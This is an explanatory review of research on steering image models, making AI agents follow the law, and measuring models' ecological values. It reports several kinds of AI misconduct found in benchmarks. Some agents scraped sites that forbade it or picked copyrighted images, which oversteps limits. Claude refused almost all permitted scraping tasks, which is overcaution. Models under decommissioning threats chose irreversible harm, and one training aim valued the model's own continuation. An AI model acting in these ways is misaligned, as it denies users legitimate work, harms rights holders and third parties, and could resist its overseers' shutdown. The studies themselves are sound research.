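The first term moves unsafe states toward their safe counterparts. The second penalises the map for changing states that are already safe. A separate gate can switch steering off when an activation doesn't resemble the unsafe examples.

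The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the rest, using the diffusion model Z-Image and the autoregressive model Infinity. An automatic judge classified the pictures as safe or unsafe. The table shows each method's best setting, with caption match measured on ordinary prompts.

| Model | Method | Unsafe pictures | Caption match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 |
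| Z-Image | Difference of averages | 9.6% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image | Earlier linear map | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| Z-Image | Transport map | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | No steering | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Infinity | Difference of averages | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Earlier linear map | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Infinity | Transport map | 4.8% | 0.32 |

The linear map has the lowest unsafe rate because it ruins the pictures, so a safety score means little without a quality score. The transport map is clearly the best compromise between safety and quality on Infinity. On Z-Image, its lead over a simple difference of averages is only six pictures out of 230, and its best setting there didn't use the gate. The researchers didn't report FID for either model, so the results don't show whether the pictures lost quality in ways that don't affect how well they match their captions.

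Some of the content is unsafe only in certain contexts. One pair contrasts a spiderweb tattoo with the same tattoo containing a swastika. The swastika is also a religious symbol in Hinduism and Buddhism, so a model steered away from it might leave it out of a picture of a temple.

### Guidance from a second model

Tan and colleagues use a second model that already recognises the unwanted concept to check the estimated picture at each step. This model can be CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, or a vision-language model, which can answer questions such as whether the picture contains nudity. If the estimated probability that the concept is present is above 50%, the program calculates how each number in the latent affects the score and adjusts the latent to lower the score.

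In theory, this samples pictures from

p(*y*|*x*) ∝ π(*y*|*x*) · exp(−λ*E*(*y*)),

where *E* is the logarithm of the probability that picture *y* contains the concept. This is the steering formula from earlier with a penalty in place of the reward. Suppose that two pictures are equally likely at first, and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of containing nudity. With λ at 1, the second picture becomes nine times as likely as the first.

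The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four collections of prompts chosen to produce nudity. Without steering, 68% to 95% of the pictures were unsafe. With the vision-language model as guide, the range was 1% to 12%. FID rose only from 20.50 to 21.11. (The original model's FID is higher here than in the CASteer study, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.)

The result was less convincing on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Guidance from CLIP reduced the share of unsafe images from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID nearly doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26, which Tan and colleagues call a slight degradation. Guidance also slows generation. On the older model, a picture took 4.0 seconds without steering, 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model.

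Conveniently, the operator can add a concept by typing its name. In tests with ten celebrities, the method suppressed up to nine at once while the model still drew the others. This could help a provider respond to people who ask not to be depicted. But the researchers chose celebrities whom CLIP recognised well, and CLIP wouldn't recognise most of the private individuals whose pictures people edited with Grok.

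### Adding what is missing

A developer can reverse the sign of a vector to add a concept instead of removing it. Gaintseva and colleagues used this to add apples, hats and happiness to pictures, but they show examples without measurements. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) tested adding two styles, cyberpunk and steampunk, to the image model FLUX on 512 prompts. As the strength increases, its example pictures smoothly take on neon colours or metallic textures, while the main content stays the same.

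However, adding a culture is much harder than adding neon. CASteer can measure how much of an unwanted concept is in a patch and subtract that amount. No similar calculation shows how much "Ghana" a picture of a Ghanaian kitchen should contain, so someone has to choose how strongly to steer. Removal also succeeds as long as the concept is absent, whatever replaces it, while adding a culture to a picture of a ceremony requires the right clothes, food and people.

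Fair representation also depends on the whole set of pictures. Suppose one house in ten in a district has a thatched roof, but a model draws thatch in nine pictures out of ten. Each picture could show a real house, but together they misrepresent the district. Erasing thatch from the model would reduce the share to zero, which is also wrong, and the model could no longer draw a thatched house for someone who wants one. The developer needs a target for how often each feature appears, and the right target changes with the prompt, as Google discovered with Gemini's pictures of German soldiers.

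Image models may already contain the cultural knowledge that their pictures lack. In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) found that these models often produce culturally neutral or English-biased pictures when the prompt is a plain noun in another language, such as "a traditional building" in Turkish. To measure this, they collected 7,932 captioned images from 15 language regions. Two vision-language models then tried to identify the region from each generated picture, and could also answer "unrecognisable".

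Prompts that named the culture did much better than plain nouns, with 44.4% of pictures identified correctly for one image model and 35.6% for another. The researchers then searched the second model's text encoder for features that respond to cultural words. Disabling these features reduced accuracy from 35.6% to 7.7%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen features reduced it only to 33.0%. This is good evidence that the model relies on a small set of features for recognisable cultural detail.

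Shi and colleagues restore that detail by multiplying these features by 1 + λ during generation, or by training a small module at the same layer. They report consistent improvements from both methods.

But their measure has a serious weakness. It gives higher scores to pictures from which a model can guess the region, and many real places don't look distinctive. An accurate picture of a modern flat in Istanbul might count as "unrecognisable", while one with a carpet, a tea glass and a view of a mosque would score well. The researchers told annotators to reject stereotypes when they built the dataset, but the score itself can't distinguish a typical detail from an exaggerated one.

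### Caricature

Exaggerated detail can enter before the image model runs. Some commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, usually without showing the user the new version. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger et al., 2026) studies this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5.

They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, including housing, work, religion and policing. They submitted each prompt in English with no place named, then in local languages with a place added, such as "a living room in Italy". With 15 languages and 31 combinations of language and place, the total came to 8,960 prompts.

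One measure is the distance in meaning between the rewritten prompt for a place and the rewritten prompt with no place. A large distance isn't a fault by itself, because a living room in Italy should differ from one in Japan. It becomes a problem if the system adds the same few things to everything. The researchers therefore calculated a flattening score,

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2,

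where prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place, and spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 40% of the added words were distinctive and the top ten reached 70% of the prompts, the score would be 0.55.

The United States was closest to the default. The systems changed prompts about non-Western and non-English-speaking places far more, and added narrow, stereotypical vocabulary to prompts on unrelated subjects. Translation may account for some of the measured distance for GPT-Image, since it returned about half of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English and the researchers had to translate them. The other two systems always answered in English, so translation can't explain their results.

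Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts affects the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't revise prompts themselves. The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. This is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the difference, because all other settings stayed the same, but the experiment covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India.

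This part of the problem should be relatively easy to fix, since developers can change the rewriting model's instructions without retraining the image model. But removing the rewriting step could bring back the bland or English-biased defaults that Shi and colleagues found. The bank would have to look for both errors, especially if it strengthened a cultural vector until the pictures looked "Ghanaian".

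*Culture in Action* (2025) tests directly for exaggeration in pictures of social activities. For celebrations in China, the most exaggerated details were pagoda-style roofs, traditional silk robes and red lanterns. For eating in the United States, they were fast food, suburban houses and pickup trucks, so a country close to the default can be caricatured too. The method compares each picture with a list of reference details and passes written feedback to an image-editing model. A language model wrote lists of details for this work, and human checkers approved about 90% of them. The published examples show that editing can correct individual pictures, but a system that edits one picture at a time can't detect whether lanterns appear in too many pictures overall.

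A culture includes social norms as well as objects. *CulturalFrames* (2025) turns descriptions of family life and etiquette in each country into prompts that test whether a model can depict those norms. For the brochure, the bank might care more about who sits at the table when the family discusses the loan than about the pattern on the tablecloth.

People from the place shown can judge such details better than an automatic score can. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked eight groups to evaluate pictures of their own countries. Participants repeatedly complained about inappropriate clothing, and several groups noticed elements borrowed from other countries. A Ugandan participant objected that a "house type does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

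Even a national panel can miss mistakes. Participants from French-speaking Switzerland overlooked one inconsistency, perhaps because they were less familiar with the Central Swiss and German cultures involved. The bank should therefore show people who live near the wetland twenty pictures at a time, because they can't tell from one picture that the model draws thatched roofs everywhere.

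## Getting models to follow the law

A legislature has already written the rule for the wetland permit, whereas the bank has to ask local people whether a brochure picture looks right. A developer who wants a model to follow that rule can start from the published text, and courts can settle disagreements about what it means. The developer still has to choose which laws to include, get the model to apply them and test whether it does.

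### Three ways to use law in design

Kolt and colleagues propose using legal rules to specify what a model should do. The model would follow the law that binds a person in the same role, whether or not that law also binds the model. A model that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, and one that builds websites would respect copyright. Some legal scholars who write about "law-following AI" would go further and amend the law to place duties on AI systems themselves. That might require treating these systems as legal actors, as the law already treats companies.

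They also propose borrowing methods of legal interpretation. Suppose a system prompt instructs a model to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to work out from public information who runs an anonymous social media account. The instruction doesn't settle whether the model should help. A lawyer would look at how earlier decisions treated similar requests and ask what the instruction was for, and a developer could train a model to reason in the same way.

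Finally, law offers tested designs for relationships in which one party acts for another. Under agency law, employees have to stay within the authority they were given and sometimes have to ask for clarification. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has to put the other person's interests first. This duty could conflict with the Ghanaian bank's business, since the bank earns interest when a customer mortgages land. An adviser designed as a fiduciary would disclose that conflict and might recommend a smaller loan or none.

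According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec already requires compliance with applicable law, and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. But telling a model to obey the law leaves many decisions open.

| Decision | Main options | Example for the wetland adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Law of the place where the system operates, or where the developer, user or affected people are | Apply Ghanaian law, because the land is there |
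| Areas of law | Private law, such as property and tort; public law, such as criminal and constitutional law | Include permits and mortgages; decide whether to include labour law |
| Interpretive method | Ordinary meaning of the words, or purpose of the rule | Decide whether a gravel car park counts as a "building" |
| Level of assurance | A measured probability of compliance, or a formal guarantee | Mention the permit in 99% of relevant plans, or in all of them |
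| Enforcement | Technical measures or legal sanctions | Block plans that omit the permit, or rely on the courts |

A formal guarantee is realistic only for rules that a programmer can turn into code. Ordinary software can calculate whether a building is within 50 metres of the water and add a warning whenever it is, but it can't determine whether a lender took reasonable care. For rules like that, a bank would have to accept some rate of error and measure it.

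The choice of jurisdiction also affects how a developer supplies the law to a model. Kolt and colleagues suggest databases of current law for each jurisdiction, which the model can search when it answers. Like a written filter policy, a database is easy to update when the law changes.

### The case for law as a minimum

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, to which developers would add other aims. They argue mainly that democratic lawmaking has a legitimacy that a company's own principles lack.

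They also argue that law is more detailed than developers' principles. Courts test legal rules in real disputes, and each decision clarifies how a rule applies to particular facts. Law also has procedures for resolving conflicts between rules, such as testing whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. A model given a short list of principles may have to be both helpful and harmless, with no guidance on what to do when it can't be both.

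Another advantage is that many people who disagree about ethics still expect AI systems to obey the law. Users and developers also have a financial reason to want this, because it reduces their risk of liability. An adviser that reliably mentioned permits would probably be worth more to the bank than one that didn't, even if it cost more to build.

The legitimacy argument is much weaker where people have no say in making the law. Some laws have also supported slavery, genocide and racial discrimination. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system clearly wouldn't comply with such laws, but they find less extreme cases harder, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority with too little political power to change it but that no court has found unlawful. A system that can decide for itself which laws to follow may apply the law unequally and weaken the rule of law, while one that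 can't may help to enforce an injustice.

One response is to have the system follow international human rights law where national law violates it. This would rule out the worst cases, but someone would have to decide when a national law violates a right, and courts often disagree about that.

Obeying the law can also be too low a standard, because the law doesn't cover much of what people value. Legislators wrote most laws for people, whose speed and numbers are limited. One person looking for a loophole in market rules may do little damage, but thousands of AI agents searching at once could do a lot. In other cases, strict obedience is too restrictive. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays within the speed limit in a medical emergency, although most people would want it to speed.

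Many laws are also hard to apply to models because they depend on what a person intended or knew. If a consultant falsely tells an investor that a site has no flood risk, whether this is fraud usually depends on what the consultant knew. There is no agreed way to apply this test to a language model. A developer could partly avoid the problem by judging conduct instead, for example by asking whether a careful consultant would have checked the flood map first. This would probably work for negligence, but it would change what fraud means.

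These objections are good reasons not to treat legal compliance as the whole of alignment, but weaker reasons to reject it as a minimum for ordinary business tasks, where most of the relevant rules are uncontroversial.

### Agents and websites that forbid scraping

According to Kolt and colleagues, developers don't generally design current AI systems to comply with the law. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) measured how far these systems comply anyway when scraping, a common task in which software automatically collects a website's content. It tested agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Many sites prohibit scraping in their terms of service. Others use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may not open.

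The researchers started with 3,000 of the world's most visited websites and kept the 1,895 that were suitable. Of these, 1,626 explicitly prohibited scraping and 269 did not. GPT-5.2 labelled the sites, and the researchers agreed with about 98% of its labels in a sample they checked by hand.

They then asked agents built on six models to scrape each site's landing page. An agent complied if it did not scrape a forbidden site's content. The request had eight versions, ranging from a plain instruction to a strong legal warning with the site's rules, and one version told the agent to ignore the rules. The table shows compliance on forbidden sites for four of these versions.

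| | Plain request | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 5% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 5% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Under 5% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Under 5% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Under 5% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

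Giving agents links to the rules made little difference. With links in the prompt, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied in only 14.2% of cases. Pasting the text of the rules into the prompt, without adding a warning, raised compliance to 83.6% for Claude, 75.2% for Gemini and 73.9% for GPT-5.2, but Qwen stayed at 2.9%.

Agents may violate scraping rules partly because the rules are in two places, robots.txt and the terms of service. Of the sites that forbid scraping, 1,024 (63%) do so only in their terms of service. An agent that relies on robots.txt will wrongly treat all of these as permitted. The researchers examined 1,260 violations, and the agent gave a reason in 535 of them. In 69.7% of the reasons, the agent said that robots.txt allowed scraping, and in another 18.5% it misread the terms as permission.

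Imperial and colleagues therefore attribute most violations to faulty legal interpretation rather than disregard for the rules. This is plausible, but agents gave no reason in more than half of the sampled violations, and a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action.

These results also have limited legal significance. Whether terms of service are enforceable depends on the country and the purpose of the scraping, so an agent that violated them in the test didn't necessarily break the law. A single visit to a landing page does little harm, and agents might be more careful with a more serious offence. The tests covered English-language sites, with one attempt at each, and newer models may behave differently.

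### Refusing a task and applying a rule

Claude's 99.7% compliance when told to ignore the rules looks like the best result in the study. But with the same instruction, it also refused 98.5% of the tasks on sites that didn't prohibit scraping. To find out whether an agent is applying a rule, a tester has to compare the two rates:

gap = share of forbidden tasks refused − share of permitted tasks refused.

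The gap is zero for an agent that refuses everything or refuses nothing, and 100 percentage points for one that applies the rule perfectly. "Permitted" means only that the site has no explicit prohibition.

| | Forbidden tasks refused | Permitted tasks refused | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to obey the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
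| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
| People, plain request | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

With the rules in the prompt, Claude and Gemini distinguished well between the two kinds of site. When told to ignore the rules, Claude hardly distinguished between them at all. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found blanket refusals that didn't consider whether the site prohibited scraping. They suggest that the wording of the request triggered a safety mechanism.

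These refusals protect nobody when a site has no rule against scraping, though one could defend them because a careful human assistant might also decline to work for someone who says to ignore the rules. They depended more on the wording of the request than on what the user would receive. OpenAI's o3 had a similar weakness when it refused the sinister-sounding question about fireworks and answered the harmless-sounding one.

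The human results come from 180 people, who each decided whether to press a "scrape" button for 15 sites. The button only displayed a saved page, so nobody scraped anything. After a plain request, people complied in 48.9% of cases and most agents in under 5%, although the study's abstract describes human compliance as comparable to that of AI agents. People were more cautious than the agents, but they weren't good at telling the sites apart. Those who opened the terms of service complied 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those who didn't.

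Imperial and colleagues suggest that model providers could be required to put instructions like the successful ones in their system prompts, since few users would paste in a contract themselves. This would be an easy improvement, but even Claude, which complied 85.9% of the time, scraped about one forbidden site in seven. Agents also largely stopped checking the live site once the prompt contained the rules, so a user could mislead them by pasting in false terms.

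### Choosing a lawful alternative

In the scraping test, an agent could comply only by declining the task. Many real tasks can be done either lawfully or unlawfully, and a useful agent has to find the lawful way. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether agents do so by asking them to choose a picture for a commercial website, a T-shirt or cap, or a presentation to investors.

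The agents could choose from 200 photographs. Half were public-domain images from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted images from a commercial picture library. The researchers matched the photographs in pairs for subject and visual quality, so the agents couldn't tell a picture's copyright status by looking at it. But they could open each file's copyright notice with one of their tools.

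They tested 11 models with four prompts and ran each combination of model, task and prompt 240 times. The table shows how often an agent chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks, for five of the models.

| | Neutral request | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
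| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 18.8% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.7% |
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 47.6% |

After a neutral request, even the best models did only modestly better than an agent picking at random, which would choose a copyrighted picture half the time. They could do much better when told to respect copyright. As with scraping, the main problem seems to be that agents don't check the law unless someone reminds them.

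Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations and found that in about 45% of them the agent never opened the copyright notice. In another 25%, it read the notice but chose the picture anyway, because it assumed that files in a project folder were already licensed or because it lost track of which pictures it had ruled out. The agent acknowledged the legal risk but followed the user's wishes in only about 10% of the violations.

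When told not to worry about licences, all seven commercial models chose fewer copyrighted pictures than after a neutral request, perhaps because the word "licences" prompted them to check, while all four models with published weights chose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that these four followed the instruction. But a model that ignored licences should choose copyrighted pictures about 50% of the time. Llama 4 Scout chose them 65.7% of the time, which suggests that it favoured them, for reasons the study doesn't explain.

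The agents completed the task in more than 98% of runs, so the commercial models weren't improving their scores by refusing. This kind of compliance is more useful than Claude's blanket refusal to scrape, because the user still gets a picture.

People did about as well as the best models after a neutral request and much better when told to respect copyright. The comparison is rough because the study had only 176 participants for its 12 combinations of task and prompt, or about 15 for each if everyone did one task. The study also treats copyright as a yes-or-no question under US law and leaves out exceptions such as fair use.

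Kolt co-wrote both benchmarks and the survey that argues for legal alignment. The benchmarks use public data and simple measures that others can check, but tests from researchers less committed to the idea would be useful.

### Interpreting unclear rules

An agent needs little legal judgement in either benchmark, because the sites' terms are explicit and the copyright notices are clear. The permit rule could be harder to apply. A customer might want to put a gravel car park, a floating café or a market stall beside the wetland, and it isn't obvious which of these count as building.

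Lawyers have competing methods for such cases. Textualists rely on the ordinary meaning of the words, so they might conclude that a gravel car park isn't a building. Purposivists ask what the rule is for. If its purpose is to protect the reeds, a car park might need a permit as much as a warehouse does. Lawyers also use "canons of construction", general maxims for reading legal texts. Under one traditional canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to those already listed.

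*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that judges and AI models face the same basic problem of applying general rules to situations that the rule-makers didn't foresee. Both draw on patterns in past decisions, which for a model means its training data. The paper compares two theories of judging with two methods of alignment.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges should interpret the law in light of general moral principles. Caputo compares this with constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises reasoning by analogy between cases, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. This resembles alignment methods that give a model a collection of decided cases. For the bank, the case-based approach might mean collecting 50 plans that local planning officers have already ruled on and having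 the adviser compare each new plan with them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* shows that alignment and jurisprudence face similar problems, but this similarity doesn't prove that legal methods improve a model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two such methods. One adds instructions modelled on legal canons to the prompt, to limit the model's discretion when it applies a rule. The other repeatedly rewrites the rule to make it less ambiguous, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a general law. The study reports "initial promise" for both.

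Rewriting the rule seems especially practical for the bank, which could define "building" in its own instructions to include car parks and remove the need for a theory of interpretation. But the bank can't rewrite the statute, and consistent readings of it aren't necessarily correct. Even if every copy of a model interpreted the statute as requiring no permit for a floating café, a Ghanaian court could still decide that the café needs one.

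### Training models to reason from legal texts

A developer can also train a model to reach legal conclusions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Reasoner* with the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and with HIPAA, an American law that protects medical information. Their data consisted of 6,348 cases, each labelled as permitted, prohibited or not covered by the law.

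They describe each case as a flow of information. For example, a hospital (the sender) passes a patient's records (the information and its subject) to a researcher (the recipient) on condition that the patient consents. It might be lawful to share the same records with a doctor but not with an employer, so a filter that only recognises medical data can't determine whether sharing them is lawful.

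The researchers trained a small model, with seven billion weights, in two stages. First, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote out its reasoning about the cases, and the small model learned to imitate the reasoning that passed an automatic check. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, giving the small model a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
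|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| After imitation | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.67% | 87.71% | 81.20% | 86.52% |

The study's main reported gain of 17.64 points compares the final model with an older one that had less training in reasoning. Against the actual starting model, the gain is 8.58 points, and nearly all of it comes from imitation. Reinforcement learning added less than one point to the average. Most of that came from HIPAA, where the test set has only about 43 cases, so one more correct answer would account for the rise. The GDPR score is also less impressive than it looks, because 78% of the GDPR cases in the data are prohibited, and a model that always answered "prohibited" would probably score close to 78%.

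The result is still encouraging. A small model slightly outperformed its teacher, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge rose by about two points, so learning legal reasoning evidently didn't damage its other abilities.

Most of those cases concern disputes rather than the requests people make of a chatbot. In *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers therefore generated new cases directly from legal texts. They arranged each law as a tree of chapters, articles and clauses. For every path from the top of the tree to a final clause, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one case of prohibited conduct by or with an AI system and one of permitted conduct. This gave 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR.

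They used half of the cases to train a model with eight billion weights, again first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 10.45% on the AI Act and 11.85% on the GDPR. Having equal numbers of prohibited and permitted cases is an improvement, because the model can't score well by judging every case prohibited.

However, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the cases, labelled which ones were prohibited and generated the reasoning that the model was trained to imitate. A high score may therefore mean that the model has learned DeepSeek's interpretation of the law, including any mistakes. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics and law rated a sample of 50 cases for each law from 1 to 5. Their ratings for how well the cases matched the legal rules averaged about 96% when converted to percentages, but no court or regulator has ruled on these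 cases.

Both experiments also test only whether a model can judge a described case. The scraping agents could often read the relevant rules and still broke them, so a model that recognises a GDPR violation in a test might still commit one when a user wants a task done quickly.

In *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to measure this gap between judgement and conduct. Their system turns legal texts into small rules that a program can check, such as whether an agent obtained authorisation before it opened a file. It then builds a simulated workplace with databases and user accounts, and gives the agent a task that is easier to complete by breaking a rule. Some requests are presented as coming from the chief executive, and others include an urgent deadline or an appeal to sympathy.

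The program checks everything the agent did, because the agent's final answer may not reveal a violation. The bank's adviser could produce an accurate loan report after reading a neighbour's financial records without permission. A filter that examined only the report would find nothing wrong.

### Respecting copyright in the model itself

An agent can avoid copyrighted pictures by checking their notices, but a model may also reproduce protected text or images that it memorised in training. One way to prevent this is to leave the material out of the training data. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre took this approach with Apertus, a language model whose weights they published in September 2025. They excluded content from websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers, and applied these opt-outs retroactively to text that others had collected.

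This respects the wishes of site owners who use robots.txt. But in the scraping study's sample, 63% of the sites that prohibited scraping did so only in their terms of service, so checking robots.txt alone would miss most of them. Copies of a protected text from other sites may also remain in the training data. A model trained on lawful data could still give unlawful advice, so a bank that used Apertus would still have to test whether the model mentioned the permit.

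Another approach allows protected works in the training data but limits their effect on the output. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) bases its method on what a copyright owner usually has to prove in court, which is that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. A model is *k*-near access-free for a prompt *x* if, for every protected work and every output *y*,

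p(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^*k* · safe(*y*|*x*),

where "safe" is the model trained without that work.

Suppose a model that has never seen a poem would write its first verse by coincidence once in a trillion attempts. If *k* is 10, the factor is 1,024, so the protected model may write the verse at most about once in a billion attempts. If *k* is 30, the factor is about a billion, and the limit rises to about once in a thousand. The protection therefore depends heavily on *k*, and the definition doesn't specify what value a court should accept.

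A developer can achieve this by splitting the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. For every output, the combined system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales the results:

p(*y*|*x*) = min(*q*₁(*y*|*x*), *q*₂(*y*|*x*)) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z* is the sum of the lower probabilities. One of the two models never saw the poem, so the combined probability can't exceed that model's probability divided by *Z*. This makes *k* equal to log₂(1/*Z*). If *Z* is 0.25, then *k* is 2, and the chance of the verse is at most four in a trillion, even if the other model had memorised it. The guarantee fails if copies of the poem are in both halves, which could easily happen with a famous one.

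*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still let users copy a work word for word. The limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose that *k* is 10 and a user asks for a novel one word at a time, supplying the text so far. If the safe model would give the correct next word at least once in 1,024 attempts, the protected model may give it every time. The user could assemble long passages without any single answer breaking the limit.

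The definition also doesn't guarantee protection when a prompt contains only ideas from a work. Copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may ask for a story with a similar plot. If the model responded with the author's own sentences, the user might publish them without knowing they were copied. A mathematical bound on the model's probabilities probably wouldn't help that user much in court, because the court would consider how closely the published text resembled the original.

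## Getting models to weigh ecological harm

Unlike a photographer, who can go to court over a copied picture, the reeds and birds in a wetland have only the protection that a legislature has written for them. If a plan is lawful, the bank's AI adviser will consider them only if its training or instructions give them some weight. Researchers often start with survey questions to find out how much weight models give nature by default.

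### Green answers

*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with the German public. It used an environmental survey that the German government has commissioned every two years since 1996 and that 2,552 people answered in 2024. Seventeen of the survey's statements produce a score from 0 to 10. Seven concern emotions, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, and ten concern judgements, such as whether economic growth has natural limits. The researchers put the statements to the models in German and didn't let them explain their answers. They left out eight models that got simple facts wrong or changed their answers when the order of the options changed.

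Nineteen of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both measures, and four scored lower on both. But 22 were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about 68% of Germans, so most models wouldn't stand out among the people surveyed. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin explained its score.

The researchers also asked the models for recommendations on heating, electricity, transport and food, and calculated how much carbon dioxide a person could avoid emitting by following them. The totals ranged from less than one tonne a year to about five. Most models put the climate damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between €50 and €200, below the €300 estimated by Germany's environment agency. These figures are unreliable, because switching the unit from billions to trillions in a question about how much to spend on preserving ecosystems could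 change a model's answer by orders of magnitude.

A user can also shift the answers without meaning to. In tests of three models, the researchers compared the default scores with those given after the user mentioned a role, such as finance chief or environmental campaigner. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores moved by an average of 1.93 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.74. If this carries over from surveys to advice, a property developer who mentions his job could get a less cautious plan for the wetland than a birdwatcher.

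The green attitudes that models express in surveys may not carry over to real plans, because agreeing with a statement doesn't require anyone to give anything up, while a plan might mean giving up a warehouse. Kunkel and colleagues warn that models may be green only "on paper", and cite research showing that chatbots rarely hold investors responsible for environmental damage.

A model's agreement with a statement may reveal little about its values. In an earlier study of supply chains, *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) gave five models two questionnaires, 100 times each. All five rated environmental cooperation with suppliers highly, from 5.68 to 6.98 out of 7. Llama 3.3 always gave the maximum score of 9 to the statement that being ethical and socially responsible is the most important thing a firm can do, but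 it also gave an average of 7.43 to "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters". DeepSeek V3 agreed with both statements too. The researchers suggest that the stockholder answers reflect a traditional focus on shareholders, but a tendency to agree with any statement would explain both answers.

When the prompt described a competitive, results-driven employer, the models' answers expressed more doubt that social responsibility and profit are compatible. The study didn't test how the models would choose between a cheap supplier and a clean one.

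### Decisions under pressure

In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) test models' choices instead of their opinions. Each of their 40 scenarios describes an operational decision with at least one option that benefits everyone and at least one that does serious harm for a short-term gain. They score the 22 scenarios they class as irreversible, and keep the texts private so that developers can't train on them.

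Each scenario comes in six versions, ranging from neutral to maximum pressure. The four in between add a performance target, make one metric the only objective, threaten to decommission the model, and tell it to ignore side effects.

Northen and Wang also trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to withstand this pressure. They used about 450,000 tokens of new documents, mixed with a larger amount of neutral text. The documents included 198 World Bank project evaluations, which they had adapted into accounts of decisions. The training was inspired by mutually beneficial relations in nature and favours outcomes that are good for people, for the living world and for the AI system's own continued capability. That last aim is questionable, because a model that values its own continuation might resist shutdown.

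They trained three versions at different intensities. The table shows how many times out of 22 each model chose the irreversible option.

| Pressure | Original model | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric as the only objective | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
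| Told to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

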